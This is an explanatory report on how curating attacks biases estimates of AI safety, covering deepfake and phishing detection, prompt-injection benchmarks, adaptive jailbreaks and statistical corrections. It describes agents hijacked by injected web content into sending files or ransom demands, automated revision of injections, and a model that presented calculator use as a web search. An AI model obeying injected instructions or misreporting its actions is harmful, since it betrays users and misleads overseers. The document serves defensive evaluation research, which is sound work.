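
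For the generic AI email, Czybik and colleagues did have a model write candidates and then picked the most convincing. Automatically personalised emails, at about three cents each, still beat it by a wide margin, and they also beat generic emails written by people. In this case, giving the model information about the target helped the attacker much more than choosing the best of its generic drafts. A phishing test that kept only the most polished emails could therefore miss what makes automated campaigns dangerous.

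### Deepfake detectors outside the laboratory

Detection software does much worse on fakes from the internet than on fakes from research datasets. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) describes a test set of 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, collected in 2024 from social media and from users of a deepfake-detection service.

Detectors are usually measured by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random fake a more suspicious score than a random genuine item. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. Compared with earlier benchmarks, the AUC of open-source detectors fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. A detector whose AUC fell by half from near 1 would do about as well as guessing. Commercial detectors did better, but none reached 90% accuracy, according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026).

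One explanation for the drop in detection accuracy is that people share the most convincing fakes, so the ones in circulation are better than those in research datasets. This probably accounts for some of the drop, but circulating fakes also differ from research ones in several other ways.

Compression can also make fakes harder to detect. Social media sites shrink and re-encode uploads, which can erase the faint statistical traces that detectors look for. Kamali and colleagues cite one study in which cropping and compressing images left four detection methods little better than guessing, and another in which such changes lowered accuracy only from 90% to 85%. This processing doesn't make a fake better made, and it affects clumsy fakes as much as good ones.

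The method of generation also matters. Detectors trained on images from GANs, an older kind of image generator, tend to fail on images from the diffusion models that replaced GANs. A detector can miss an ugly fake just because it wasn't trained on images from that generator. This effect is hard to separate from the effect of a fake's age, because newer fakes usually come from newer tools.

How people collected the clips may also matter. Someone who uploads a clip to a detection service is usually unsure whether it is real, so obvious fakes and obviously genuine clips are probably both rare in the uploaded part of the test set. A detector may raise more false alarms on genuine clips that look doubtful.

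Retraining can partly separate these causes. Detectors given extra training on material from *Deepfake-Eval-2024* did better than the same kind of detector without it, but still did worse than human forensic analysts. Extra training could not have helped if the fakes had been so well made that they left no traces, so at least some of the original drop came from a mismatch between old training data and new fakes. It is unclear how much of the remaining gap is due to quality.

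Another test set, Chameleon, comes closer to isolating quality because it consists of AI-generated images that deceive people, collected from online communities. According to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, the best detectors score close to chance on it. But these images were also made and processed differently from those in research datasets. Showing that hand-picking caused the low scores would require testing the same detectors on unconvincing images from the same tools, with the same compression.

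Fakes that deceive people can still be easy for software to detect. Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, to judge 363 phishing emails. These included the AI-written emails from their experiment, which about half of the recipients had clicked on. The model flagged 97.25% of the 363. It flagged none of the 18 legitimate emails, but with so few, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%.

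Picking fakes by eye could make a detector look better than it is. A person choosing the most impressive images will probably favour sharp, detailed ones, but blur and compression hide a generator's traces. If so, a detector would catch more of the hand-picked fakes than of the grainy copies that people forward to each other. This is a guess, but evaluators shouldn't assume that fakes that are hard for people to spot are also hard for software to detect.

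### Attackers who pick and attackers who publish in bulk

A hand-picked test set gives a fair estimate of the success rate of attackers who also pick their best fakes, but overstates it for attackers who don't. Someone who needs one fake photograph of a politician can make a dozen and post the best. With the Stable Diffusion prompt described above, 58% of viewers would take that image for a real photograph. If the attacker posted all 12, a typical one would fool about 41% of viewers.

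Kamali and colleagues call human curation a bottleneck for anyone who wants to produce fake images at scale. They kept one image in seven. At that rate, someone who wanted 10,000 images for a campaign would have to look through about 70,000, which would take nearly 100 hours at five seconds each. As with crude scams, it can make more sense to send everything without curating it.

AI may ease this bottleneck by doing the picking. Czybik and colleagues describe earlier research in which one language model writes a phishing email and a second criticises it until the email no longer looks suspicious. If this works well, attackers who publish in bulk could filter their output at almost no cost, and their typical fakes would start to resemble today's hand-picked ones. But the filter would select based on what the second model detects, which may differ from what people notice.

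Some attackers already combine both approaches. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines DC Weekly, a fake American news site with ties to Russia. The site mostly copied articles from other outlets until September 2023, when it began rewriting them with GPT-3. Its daily output rose to 2.4 times that of its earlier peak period. Nobody seems to have checked the results carefully, because a few articles were published with the model's notes attached, including a note that the text took a cynical tone towards the US government.

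The articles still worked without being hand-picked. Wack and colleagues randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the change and ten from after it, and showed them to 880 Americans. The AI-written articles were not significantly less persuasive, and readers found the site equally credible. Leaked notes show that the operators had AI score other outlets' stories for importance, presumably to decide which to rewrite. So even this bulk publisher was selective, though it seems to have selected topics rather than finished articles.

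Most of this material probably served as background to make the site look real. The site also helped spread more than a dozen carefully crafted false stories, mainly about corruption in Ukraine. One claimed that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts, and tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated it on social media.

Wack and colleagues analysed 22,889 articles from the site. Even if these included all of the crafted stories, a random sample of 100 would probably contain none. Such a sample would describe what the site published but miss the stories that did the most damage. Studying only the crafted stories would reveal almost nothing about the rest. As with prompt injections on the web, researchers estimating average harm would have to weight each fake by how many people saw it.

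## When is a test made only of strong attacks the right test?

DC Weekly's few crafted stories did far more damage than its thousands of ordinary articles. Someone trying to stop the next such story therefore has good reason to test on the most convincing fakes available rather than on a representative sample of the site. The same reasoning can justify testing an AI system only on strong attacks.

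### The case for ignoring weak attacks

An average success rate counts all successful attacks equally, but some do far more harm than others. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a 2025 post by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests of an AI agent on five malicious tasks. One was to send a harmless email to a stranger. Another was to email the user's five largest files to an outsider, delete the originals and demand a ransom. Attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average. An agent that always sent the harmless email and never carried out the ransom attack would be much safer than an otherwise identical agent that did the reverse, but both would have the same average.

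*A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from Scale AI, argues that one reply with instructions for a biological weapon may be more serious than a hundred minor violations. It argues that a model needs to refuse every harmful request only when a single reply could cause outsized harm, and that when harm builds up over many requests, a company can miss some of them as long as it finds and bans the users responsible. Evaluators therefore need to know whether any attack works if a chatbot might help somebody make a weapon, but if it might write spam, they need to know how much it would write before somebody noticed.

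A single strong attack can also prove that a failure is possible. If it makes a company's agent run a program from an unknown website, the company can no longer claim that the agent would never do so, even if no criminal has thought of the attack yet.

Attackers also adapt to the defences they meet. The agent in CAISI's tests used the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known attacks much better than the previous version. The strongest existing attack worked 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, and the strongest worked 81% of the time. They developed the attacks on one random set of office tasks and measured them on other tasks, so lucky selection can't explain much of the increase. The new attacks also worked in simulated banking, travel and messaging.

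Researchers have found similar gaps for more recent defences. In *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026), a guard that reduced the success rate of a fixed jailbreak to nearly zero still failed in about one episode in three once the attacker could adapt. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against defences that had low attack success rates on a fixed benchmark. The 50% is probably too high for ordinary tasks, because adaptive attacks take a lot of resources to run, so the researchers tried them on only 40 cases, all from a "vulnerable subset".

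Finally, the attacks in use today reflect what attackers currently find worthwhile. In the CV example, system C falls for 10% of the crude attacks and 2% of the polished ones, so 92 of the 1,000 doctored CVs succeed. Suppose its developers block the crude line completely. If they test the new version on the same 1,000 CVs, only two will succeed. But applicants who hear that the crude line has stopped working may copy the polished note instead, and if they all do, 20 will succeed. The defence would still be well worth having, but the estimate of two would be ten times too low because it didn't account for applicants changing their attacks. The web surveys, which found mostly crude injections, are limited in the same way as a guide to future attacks.

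### Real injections, replayed and revised

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much more dangerous real injections become when an attacker can revise them. The team, from the AI company Perplexity and two universities, started with web pages that a browser agent had read while working for its users. A browser agent is an AI system that visits websites and acts on what it finds.

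| Stage | Pages left |
|---|---|
| Pages that a classifier flagged or that contained suspicious phrases | 1,152,315 |
| After removing duplicates | 1,092,957 |
| After AI models confirmed a real injection | 58,036 |
| After rewriting pages to remove private content | 48,092 |
| After checking that the injection appears in all four page formats | 33,561 |
| After final checks | 32,187 |

The finished benchmark pairs each of the 32,187 pages with a clean copy. It also includes 6,488 pairs based on an earlier benchmark.

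The benchmark has no success filter, so an injection could be included whether or not it had worked. The biggest cut came from a validity filter. Three AI models judged each page twice, and a page stayed in if at least four of the six votes found an instruction meant to redirect an agent. This excluded injections too subtle for those models to recognise. Later stages removed another 45% of the confirmed injections, mostly for reasons that have little to do with how dangerous an injection is.

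Chen and colleagues then sampled 1,024 tasks from the part of the benchmark set aside for testing and ran them on agents built on seven different models. They first tried each injection unchanged. If it failed, an automated attacker revised it using feedback from the agent and tried again, stopping at the first success or after 64 attempts in total. The last column covers only attacks that had to change something beyond the agent's answer, such as a file or a message.

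| Model | Unchanged | After revision | After revision, attacks that had to change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93.6% | 82.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95.0% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 91.4% |

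Revising the injections raised their average success rate from 1.9% to 78.79% and changed which models looked safe. After revision, Kimi K2 was the easiest of the seven models to beat and Sonnet 5 the hardest. Replaying only the original injections would have made Kimi K2 look more than three times as safe as Sonnet 5.

These results strongly support testing with adaptive attacks, but neither average measures the average risk to users. The 1.9% counts each sampled page once, however many agents read it, and applies only when an agent has already encountered an injection. To estimate how often users are harmed, Perplexity would need to know how many pages its agent read in total, including harmless ones.

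The rate for unchanged injections also depends heavily on the definition of success. The 2.1% for Sonnet 5 counts attacks that achieved a goal fixed in advance. In a separate test, an AI judge decided whether each model had followed the injection while doing its task. On 19.7% of pages, Sonnet 5 followed an injection that it had correctly identified when asked to look for one. Its total rate in that test was therefore at least 19.7%, more than nine times the 2.1%.

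The 78.79% is the success rate when every attacker can watch the agent respond and try up to 64 times, and an attacker succeeds if any one of those tries works. Somebody who hides a line on a web page usually can't see what a visitor's agent does with it. Wang and colleagues at Scale AI argue that realistic attacks on a company's model should assume a limited number of queries, because the company can ban the user or fix the weakness. But an attacker can open an account with the same product and practise there until somebody notices. A more skilled attacker or a larger budget could also push the rate higher, so 78.79% isn't the worst case.

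The average risk depends on how many attackers go to this trouble. If a share g of all injections are as effective as the revised ones, the average success rate is:

(1 − g) × 1.9% + g × 78.8%

That comes to 2.7% if g is 1%, and 9.6% if g is 10%. Once g passes about 2.4%, more than half of successful attacks are revised injections. The calculation overstates the attacker's success, because each revised injection had worked only once and some would fail if reused. Still, even a company that cares only about average risk can't ignore strong attacks just because they are rare.

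### Why a fixed set understates the worst case

A set of strong attacks shows that the worst case is at least as bad as the strongest attack in it, but the worst case may be worse. In early research on image classifiers, developers of defences typically ran one search algorithm to look for small changes that would fool their classifier, and reported the classifier as robust when the search failed. Gilmer and colleagues call such results "potentially loose bounds (in the wrong direction)". By mid-2018, other researchers had shown that 18 published defences were less robust than their developers had reported, often because the developers' search had missed existing attacks.

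Gilmer and colleagues suggest comparing attackers who can see a classifier's inner workings with attackers who cannot. Some papers reported that the better-informed attackers succeeded less often. An attacker can always ignore extra information, so this result means that the test with the better-informed attackers was incomplete.

A fixed set of attacks also becomes weaker with age, partly because defenders can study it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the order of moves matters a great deal in security. If the attacker moves first, the defender can collect samples of the attack and train a model to resist them. In practice, the attacker can usually respond to the finished defence. Publishing a fixed set reverses that order, because the developers of every later system move second.

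Chen and colleagues show how much a defender can gain from this. They trained a small detector on 29,500 pairs from *BrowseSafe++* and tested it on the other 9,175. It classified 98.3% of the HTML pages correctly, compared with 91.1% for GPT-6 Astra, a leading general-purpose model without that training. A company could reasonably use the detector, which costs about 18 cents per 1,000 pages. But the training and test injections came from the same collection, so the 98.3% doesn't measure how well the detector would do against somebody who wrote new injections to get past it. Chen and colleagues record the date of each injection in the benchmark because attacks change over time.

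Finally, reviewers can keep only the attacks they recognise as good. Many papers on adversarial examples describe an attacker who makes tiny changes to a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker could knock the sign over instead. This takes no expertise, works in any light and from any angle, and already happens when wind blows signs down. A reviewer choosing impressive adversarial images would probably throw out a photograph of a sign lying on the ground. Gilmer and colleagues also looked for a real system whose attackers would need their changes to be invisible, and couldn't find a convincing one.

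They also tried a crude attack on what was then the best defence for a classifier of handwritten digits. They drew a straight line across the image at a random angle, leaving the digit easy to read. The attack used no knowledge of the classifier, and half the time it caused an error within six tries. The defence had withstood many attacks that made small changes to the image, because its developers had designed it to resist that kind of attack.

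Reviewers can misjudge written attacks too. *Intent Laundering* (2026) found that common safety datasets rely on overtly alarming wording, which can make models look safer than they are.

### Rare failures at scale

With enough users, a system can also fail even if no one finds a strong attack. Suppose a company runs 1,000 test queries and sees no failures. The true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, the upper end of the usual 95% confidence interval. At that rate, ten million queries would produce 30,000 failures.

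*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate such failures before they happen. The method measures each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model will give a bad reply to that query on any one try, rather than just recording whether the query produced one. This probability can be one in a million for a query that looks safe in an ordinary test.

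They then define two kinds of risk for a group of n queries. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability in the group, which is a reasonable stand-in for the best jailbreak that users will come up with. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad reply when each query runs once:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Here p₁ is the elicitation probability of the first query, and so on. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of eliciting the behavior, the aggregate risk is about 63%. A test made only of the strongest attacks would miss this risk, because none of these queries is a strong attack.

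Jones and colleagues forecast the worst-query risk from a pattern in the most dangerous queries. Each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability shrinks towards zero by roughly the same proportion. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The logarithm has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If it keeps shrinking by a third, it will be about −2.67 for 10,000 queries and −1.78 for 100,000, or probabilities of about 0.2% and 1.7%. A weakness that looked negligible in the test would then be easy to exploit in a large deployment.

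In practice, they fit this trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test. They tried it on AI-written queries asking how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is a large margin of error, but the probabilities vary so much that such a forecast is still informative. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% were that close. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance. This happened 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method.

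Jones and colleagues assume that the deployed system will face the same kinds of queries as the test, only more of them. They acknowledge that real adversaries may change their queries in response to the model, so the forecasts can't replace adaptive attacks. The forecasts are still needed because, as Jones and colleagues point out, a search for the strongest attack may find one too rare to come up in practice, and may miss other failures by looking in the wrong place.

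### Matching the test to the decision

The right test depends on what somebody will do with the result.

| Purpose | Attacks to use | Result to report |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | The strongest and most varied available, including cheap ones | Examples of failures, with no overall rate |
| Comparing systems | The same attacks on every system, plus new attacks on each with an equal budget | Both sets of rates, with the budget |
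| Estimating incidents | Attacks as they reach the system, each counted as often as it occurs | Expected number of incidents over a period |
| Deciding on release | Adaptive attacks by a realistic attacker, plus forecasts of rare failures | Which harms remain possible, how serious they are and what else could stop them |

People looking for flaws can discard weak attempts, as long as nobody treats the share of attempts that succeeded as a measure of safety. Wang and colleagues describe a red team that writes one strong jailbreak, stops, and reports a failure rate of 100%. If the team had also tried 99 jailbreaks that didn't work, the rate would have been 1%, even though the model would be equally vulnerable.

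Comparing systems is harder, because a fixed set of attacks and an adaptive attacker can rank them in opposite orders. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compared two ways of training GPT-OSS-20B to resist attacks. An adaptive attacker succeeded 57.4% of the time against the method that did better on fixed attacks, and 37.0% of the time against the other.

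Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing two rates is meaningful only if the quantities they estimate are worth comparing and the tests measure those quantities accurately. A fixed set meets the first condition because every system faces the same attacks, although it may favour a system whose developers have trained on them. An adaptive test uses different attacks on each system, so it's fair only if the attacker has the same budget for each and is about equally good at attacking all of them. When the two tests disagree, the adaptive one is usually better for predicting how a system will hold up against a determined attacker, and the fixed one for predicting how it will hold up against people who copy attacks from the internet.

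Anyone estimating incidents needs to know how often attacks occur, and a set of strong attacks can't provide that. Gilmer and colleagues show why this matters when a defence makes a system slightly worse at its ordinary work. Let q be the share of inputs that come from attackers. The defence reduces the total number of errors only if q is larger than:

loss / (loss + gain)

A defence's loss is the drop in accuracy on ordinary inputs, and its gain is the rise in accuracy under attack. In one example, an image classifier's defence is worth using only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time. A defence that lowers accuracy by two percentage points on ordinary inputs and raises it by 26 under attack would have the same threshold, because 2/(2 + 26) is about 7.1%.

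This rule treats all errors as equally harmful. If an error under attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold in the made-up example falls from 7.1% to less than 0.1%. A company can then justify defending against strong attacks without knowing exactly how common they are. If the harm is mild, it needs a decent estimate of q before accepting a defence that makes the system worse for everyone else.

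Sometimes the common attack is the right one to prepare for. Gilmer and colleagues praise earlier work on a spam filter that could cope with deliberately misspelt words. The filter would still have failed against the best possible attack, but it dealt with what spammers were doing at the time.

A decision to release a system needs the most evidence, because it depends on both the worst attack and everything that might stop it. Wang and colleagues say evaluators should ask what the attackers want, how many there are, what computing power they have, whether they know which model they face, and whether they can keep probing it. Evaluators also need to test the safeguards around the model, both together and individually, because a strong filter can hide the weakness of the model behind it, and two safeguards that miss the same attacks may be no better than one.

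A test made only of strong prompts can be the wrong test if a company plans to release a model's weights, because an attacker can then download the model and retrain it. Wang and colleagues note that a few rounds of retraining are generally enough to break the safeguards. A model that refused every jailbreak in the hardest benchmark could still be unsafe to release this way, because the attacker wouldn't need a jailbreak.

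## How can evaluators measure and correct the bias?

Evaluators who want an average rate can usually correct a curated set if they saved the attempts they rejected, or if they know how likely each kind of attempt was to be kept. Without either, they can only guess at the correction, so the bias is easiest to deal with before anyone discards any attempts.

### What to write down

For every attempt, a team should log the attack, who or what produced it, the system it targeted, the date and the result. If someone rejects the attempt, the team should also record who rejected it and why. Common reasons include "duplicate", "unclear label", "didn't work" and "looked clumsy", and each distorts the success rate differently.

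*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this standard. It describes a public contest in which 839 people attacked a simulated email assistant. To win, an attacker's email had to turn up in the assistant's search of the mailbox, get past the defences and make the assistant send a particular message. The organisers released all 461,640 submissions, including failures, each labelled with its team, time and the steps it passed. Of the 208,095 distinct prompts, about 29,000 made the assistant call its email tool, and about 3,000 of those also evaded the defences. Anyone who builds a test set from the 3,000 can see that they are 1.4% of the distinct prompts and can go back to the rest. The team labels also let researchers calculate error margins by team, which matters when a few contestants send thousands of similar attacks.

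A team that can't safely publish its attacks could run its full benchmark for outsiders on request, as Dziemian and colleagues offer to do with the Arena's. It could also release one row of data per attempt, listing the attempt's type, result and reason for rejection but not its text.

This log also provides the keep probabilities, which in the CV example are 5% for crude attacks and 80% for polished ones. The log works best if the team lists the types of attack before it starts. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on testing AI systems, recommends a written specification with the categories of attack, a minimum number for each, the intended spread of difficulty and the scoring rules. Empty categories are then easy to spot. The team can also add a random 5% of the rejects to the set, labelled as rejects, so that every type of attack has some chance of being included.

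### Inverse-probability weighting

If reviewers kept one crude attack in 20, each crude attack in the curated set has to stand for 20 in the pool. Inverse-probability weighting does exactly this, by counting each kept attack 1/s times, where s is its keep probability. According to *Inverse Probability Weighting in a Post-Bayesian World* (2026), it also goes by the names importance weighting and Horvitz–Thompson weighting, the latter after a 1952 paper on sampling. The estimate is:

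weighted rate = (sum of Y/s over the kept attacks) / (number of attacks in the pool)

For system A, the expected figures are:

| Type | Attacks kept | Weight | Attacks represented | Successes among those kept | Successes represented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 45 | 1/0.05 = 20 | 900 | 0.45 | 9 |
| Polished | 80 | 1/0.80 = 1.25 | 100 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 125 | | 1,000 | 16.45 | 29 |

The weighted rate is 29/1,000, or 2.9%, which is the true rate. The same weights can be used for systems B and C, giving 5.3% and 9.2%, because the weights depend on what the reviewers did and not on the system being tested. If the team no longer knows the size of the pool, it can divide by the sum of the weights instead.

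The weighted rate is right on average, but any single estimate may be inaccurate. On average, 0.45 of the 45 crude attacks would beat system A, but the actual count is always a whole number. About 64% of the time, none will succeed, and the weighted rate will come out near 2%. If one does succeed, it counts as 20 successes and adds two percentage points. The standard error is about 1.4 points for system A, roughly what a random sample of 125 attacks would give. For system C, whose failures come mostly from crude attacks, it is 4.0 points, roughly what a random sample of 50 would give. The team can improve C's estimate by keeping more crude attacks, but keeping more polished ones would make almost no difference.

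### When the weights miss part of the selection

*Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on safety models for AI-designed drugs, sets out when this kind of weighting works. Evaluators must know or be able to estimate each case's probability of being kept, and no probability may be zero. Among cases with the same recorded traits, selection must also be unrelated to the outcome.

Reviewers can easily break that last condition by glancing at the results. Suppose nine crude attacks beat system A when the team first ran them, and the reviewers keep all nine plus 36 crude attacks that failed. They still keep 5% of the crude attacks. With 16 successes among the polished attacks they keep, 25 of the 125 kept attacks succeeded, or 20%. Weighting by type gives (9 × 20 + 16 × 1.25) / 1,000, which is also 20%, so the correction doesn't change the estimate. If the log records how results affected the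 reviewers' choices, the team can use a weight of 1 for the successful crude attacks and 24.75 for the failed ones, which brings the estimate back to 2.9%.

*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) reports the same failure in a simulation of heart-disease prediction, where a patient's chance of having a test depended on two factors. Weighting by one factor did not improve the predictions. Weighting by the true probabilities, which took both factors into account, raised the model's AUC to 0.638 (guessing scores 0.5).

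A partial correction can also look convincing when nobody has the full data to check it against. Pan and Pan (2026) had the full data in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*. They gave the model GLM-5.3 1,000 arithmetic problems, then changed one intermediate value in each and checked whether the model's new answer was right. It was right for 50.7% of all the problems, but for 58.1% of the problems that the model had also solved in their original form. Some researchers report only the second kind of figure. Weighting by the number of steps that could be changed, a rough measure of difficulty, removed only 23–34% of the 7.4-point gap. Either selection favoured easier problems in ways that the number of steps didn't capture, or it worked through something other than difficulty.

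Pan and Pan recommend scoring every case whenever possible, and their advice also applies to attacks. If the team still has the rejected attacks and a program can judge the results, running 1,000 attacks may take little more work than running 125, and the team then doesn't need weights.

### Auditing the rejects

Where each result needs a person to judge it, a random sample of the rejects is a good substitute for running them all. The overall rate is:

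share kept × success rate of kept attacks + share rejected × success rate of rejects

The reviewers in the CV example rejected 875 attacks, 855 crude and 20 polished. Of those 875, 12.55 (1.43%) should succeed against system A. The overall success rate is then 0.125 × 13.16% + 0.875 × 1.43%, which is 2.9%.

An audit requires fewer assumptions than weighting. The team only has to choose rejects at random and judge them by the same rules as the other attacks. It doesn't have to know the keep probabilities, sort the attacks into types or work out how the reviewers made their decisions.

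Suppose 16 of the 125 kept attacks succeed, and so do 3 of 200 randomly chosen rejects. The estimated success rate for the whole pool is 0.125 × 12.8% + 0.875 × 1.5%, or 2.9%. Because only three of the sampled rejects succeeded, the rate among rejects is uncertain, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 0.3% to 4.3%. This gives an interval of about 1.9% to 5.4% for the overall rate, which is slightly too wide because 200 is a large share of the 875 rejects. The estimate is not very precise, but it shows that 12.8% is far too high for the whole pool.

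For a large pool, the approximate number of rejects to audit is:

3.84 × r × (1 − r) × (share rejected / margin of error)²

If 1.5% of the rejects are expected to succeed and reviewers rejected 87.5% of the pool, evaluators need to test about 430 rejects for a margin of error of one percentage point, or about 1,740 for half a point. A team with only 875 rejects that wants the smaller margin might as well test them all. An audit of 200 is a reasonable first check, but even if all 200 fail, the true success rate among the rejects could be nearly 2%. A published estimate should usually rest on at least 400.

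The smaller the share of attempts that reviewers keep, the more the estimated overall rate depends on the audit of the rest. The Arena's benchmark contains about 1% of the attempts, so the overall rate depends almost entirely on the other 99%.

A random sample can also correct an automated judge. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter describes prediction-powered inference, in which a program labels everything, people label a small random sample, and the average difference between their labels and the program's on that sample becomes the correction. Suppose a judge counts 3.67% of 10,000 attempts as successes. People label 500 of them and find 15 successes, where the judge had counted 18. The correction is −3/500, or −0.6 percentage points, which lowers the estimate to 3.07%. If people and the judge disagreed about seven of the 500, the margin of error is about 1.1 points, compared with 1.5 using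 the human labels alone.

### Scoring by difficulty

A team that inherits a curated set may have no rejects to audit. It can still estimate the original rate if it knows how difficult the original examples were. Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2023), in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, tested this on photographs, pictures of clothing and handwritten digits. They measured an image's difficulty by how often a range of existing models got it wrong, and sorted the images into five bands. A model's accuracy on the original data should then be:

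sum over bands of (band's share of the original data × accuracy within the band)

To test the formula, researchers built hard datasets in several ways. The simplest combined a random sample with an equal number of the hardest remaining images. They trained and tested models on each hard dataset, used the formula to estimate the models' accuracy on the original data, and then measured that accuracy directly.

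| Images and model | Accuracy on hard set | Estimate for original data | Actual accuracy on original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, convolutional network | 69.1% | 76.4% | 76.7% |
| Photographs, simpler network | 26.6% | 33.6% | 33.8% |
| Clothing, simpler network | 57.3% | 74.3% | 75.1% |
| Clothing, simpler network, classes evened out | 65.4% | 78.8% | 75.0% |

For the simplest kind of hard dataset, all six estimates were within 0.8 points of the actual figure. The formula works if the kept examples in each band resemble the original examples in that band. The dataset in the last row breaks this condition because Mehrbakhsh and colleagues chose equal numbers of hard images from each class of clothing, which changed the mix of classes within the bands. The estimate was 3.8 points too high, but still much closer to the actual figure than the uncorrected 65.4%.

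Evaluators could group attacks into bands by the share of reference models they beat. The reference models shouldn't include the system under test, and Mehrbakhsh and colleagues add that these models should use techniques from before the hard benchmark began to influence development. Narrower bands make the examples in each band more alike but leave fewer to measure.

In the CV example, crude and polished attacks can serve as two bands, and the formula gives 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9% for system A. The formula fails if the reviewers also selected for something else. Suppose half of the crude attacks are in English and half in other languages, and system A resists all of the English ones but falls for 2% of the others. If the reviewers keep only English attacks, the measured success rate for the crude band is 0% instead of 1%, and the estimate drops to 2.0% no matter how many English attacks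 they collect.

Mehrbakhsh and colleagues recommend publishing the score for every difficulty band as a curve. Readers can then weight the bands to match the mix they expect to face. The curve also shows trade-offs that are lost in an average. In their experiments, models trained on the hard data generally did better on the hardest images and worse on the easier ones.

### Attacks that no weight can bring back

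Reweighting can't recover a type of attack if reviewers discarded every example of it, because its keep probability is zero and its weight would be 1/0. It also can't recover attacks that real adversaries use but nobody put in the pool. In both cases, *Beyond survivorship bias* says recovery needs "assumptions or evidence external to the selected archive".

Gaps like this are common in tests of prompt injection. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) sorts thousands of injections from public datasets into six classes by how the text subverts a model. The table compares four of the classes across published benchmarks, a sample of 4,000 prompts from *LLMail-Inject*, and 13 publicly disclosed incidents. One attack can belong to several classes.

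| Technique | Benchmarks | *LLMail-Inject* | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating a trusted source, such as the system's own messages | 35% | 76% | 5 of 13 |
| Disguising the text | 5% | 69% | 1 of 13 |
| Social engineering | 29% | 67% | 2 of 13 |
| Inventing a scenario or role | 14% | 4% | 2 of 13 |

Two of the benchmarks, with 2,000 and 105 templates, contain no disguised text, so reweighting them could not estimate how well a system resists it. AgentDojo, another widely used benchmark, has disguised text in three of its 36 templates. Matching the contestants' mixture would require giving those three 69% of the total weight, so the estimate would mostly measure how a system handles three pieces of text.

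The contestants' mixture may not be the right target. The contestants knew which defences they faced, and many were detectors, so they had good reason to disguise their text. Disguised text is far less common in the disclosed incidents, but there are only 13 of them, and Damianakis and Psounis warn that they lean towards systems connected to tools. The right mixture probably depends on the defences of the system a company plans to release.

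A team can at least bound the effect of attack types it hasn't tested. If those types make up a share u of deployed attacks, and the rate for the rest is 2.9%, the true rate lies between (1 − u) × 2.9% and (1 − u) × 2.9% + u. That range is 2.8% to 7.8% when u is 5%, and 2.3% to 22.3% when u is 20%. The limits are so wide because they assume nothing about the missing attacks. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) also uses a bound, since weights remain biased whenever they leave out something that affected selection.

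### Taking the frequencies from real use

The most direct way to get the mixture right is to sample from real traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They drew random ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, cut each off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. They used an automated grader to check these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, they ran the same grader on its real conversations to check the forecast's accuracy.

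They compared the method with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which are real prompts selected because they had previously led a model to misbehave. For types of disallowed content whose real frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the random sample correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. The challenging prompts were right 54% of the time, about the same as chance.

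The forecasts of actual rates were less impressive. For GPT-5.4, they did about as well overall as assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The worst forecast was for how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later found 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, not to the choice of conversations.

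Most of these users aren't attackers, so the method estimates ordinary misbehaviour better than resistance to attack. The sample also left out business customers, temporary chats and everyone who had opted out of sharing data. A careful attacker might well opt out, and their attacks would then have a keep probability of zero.

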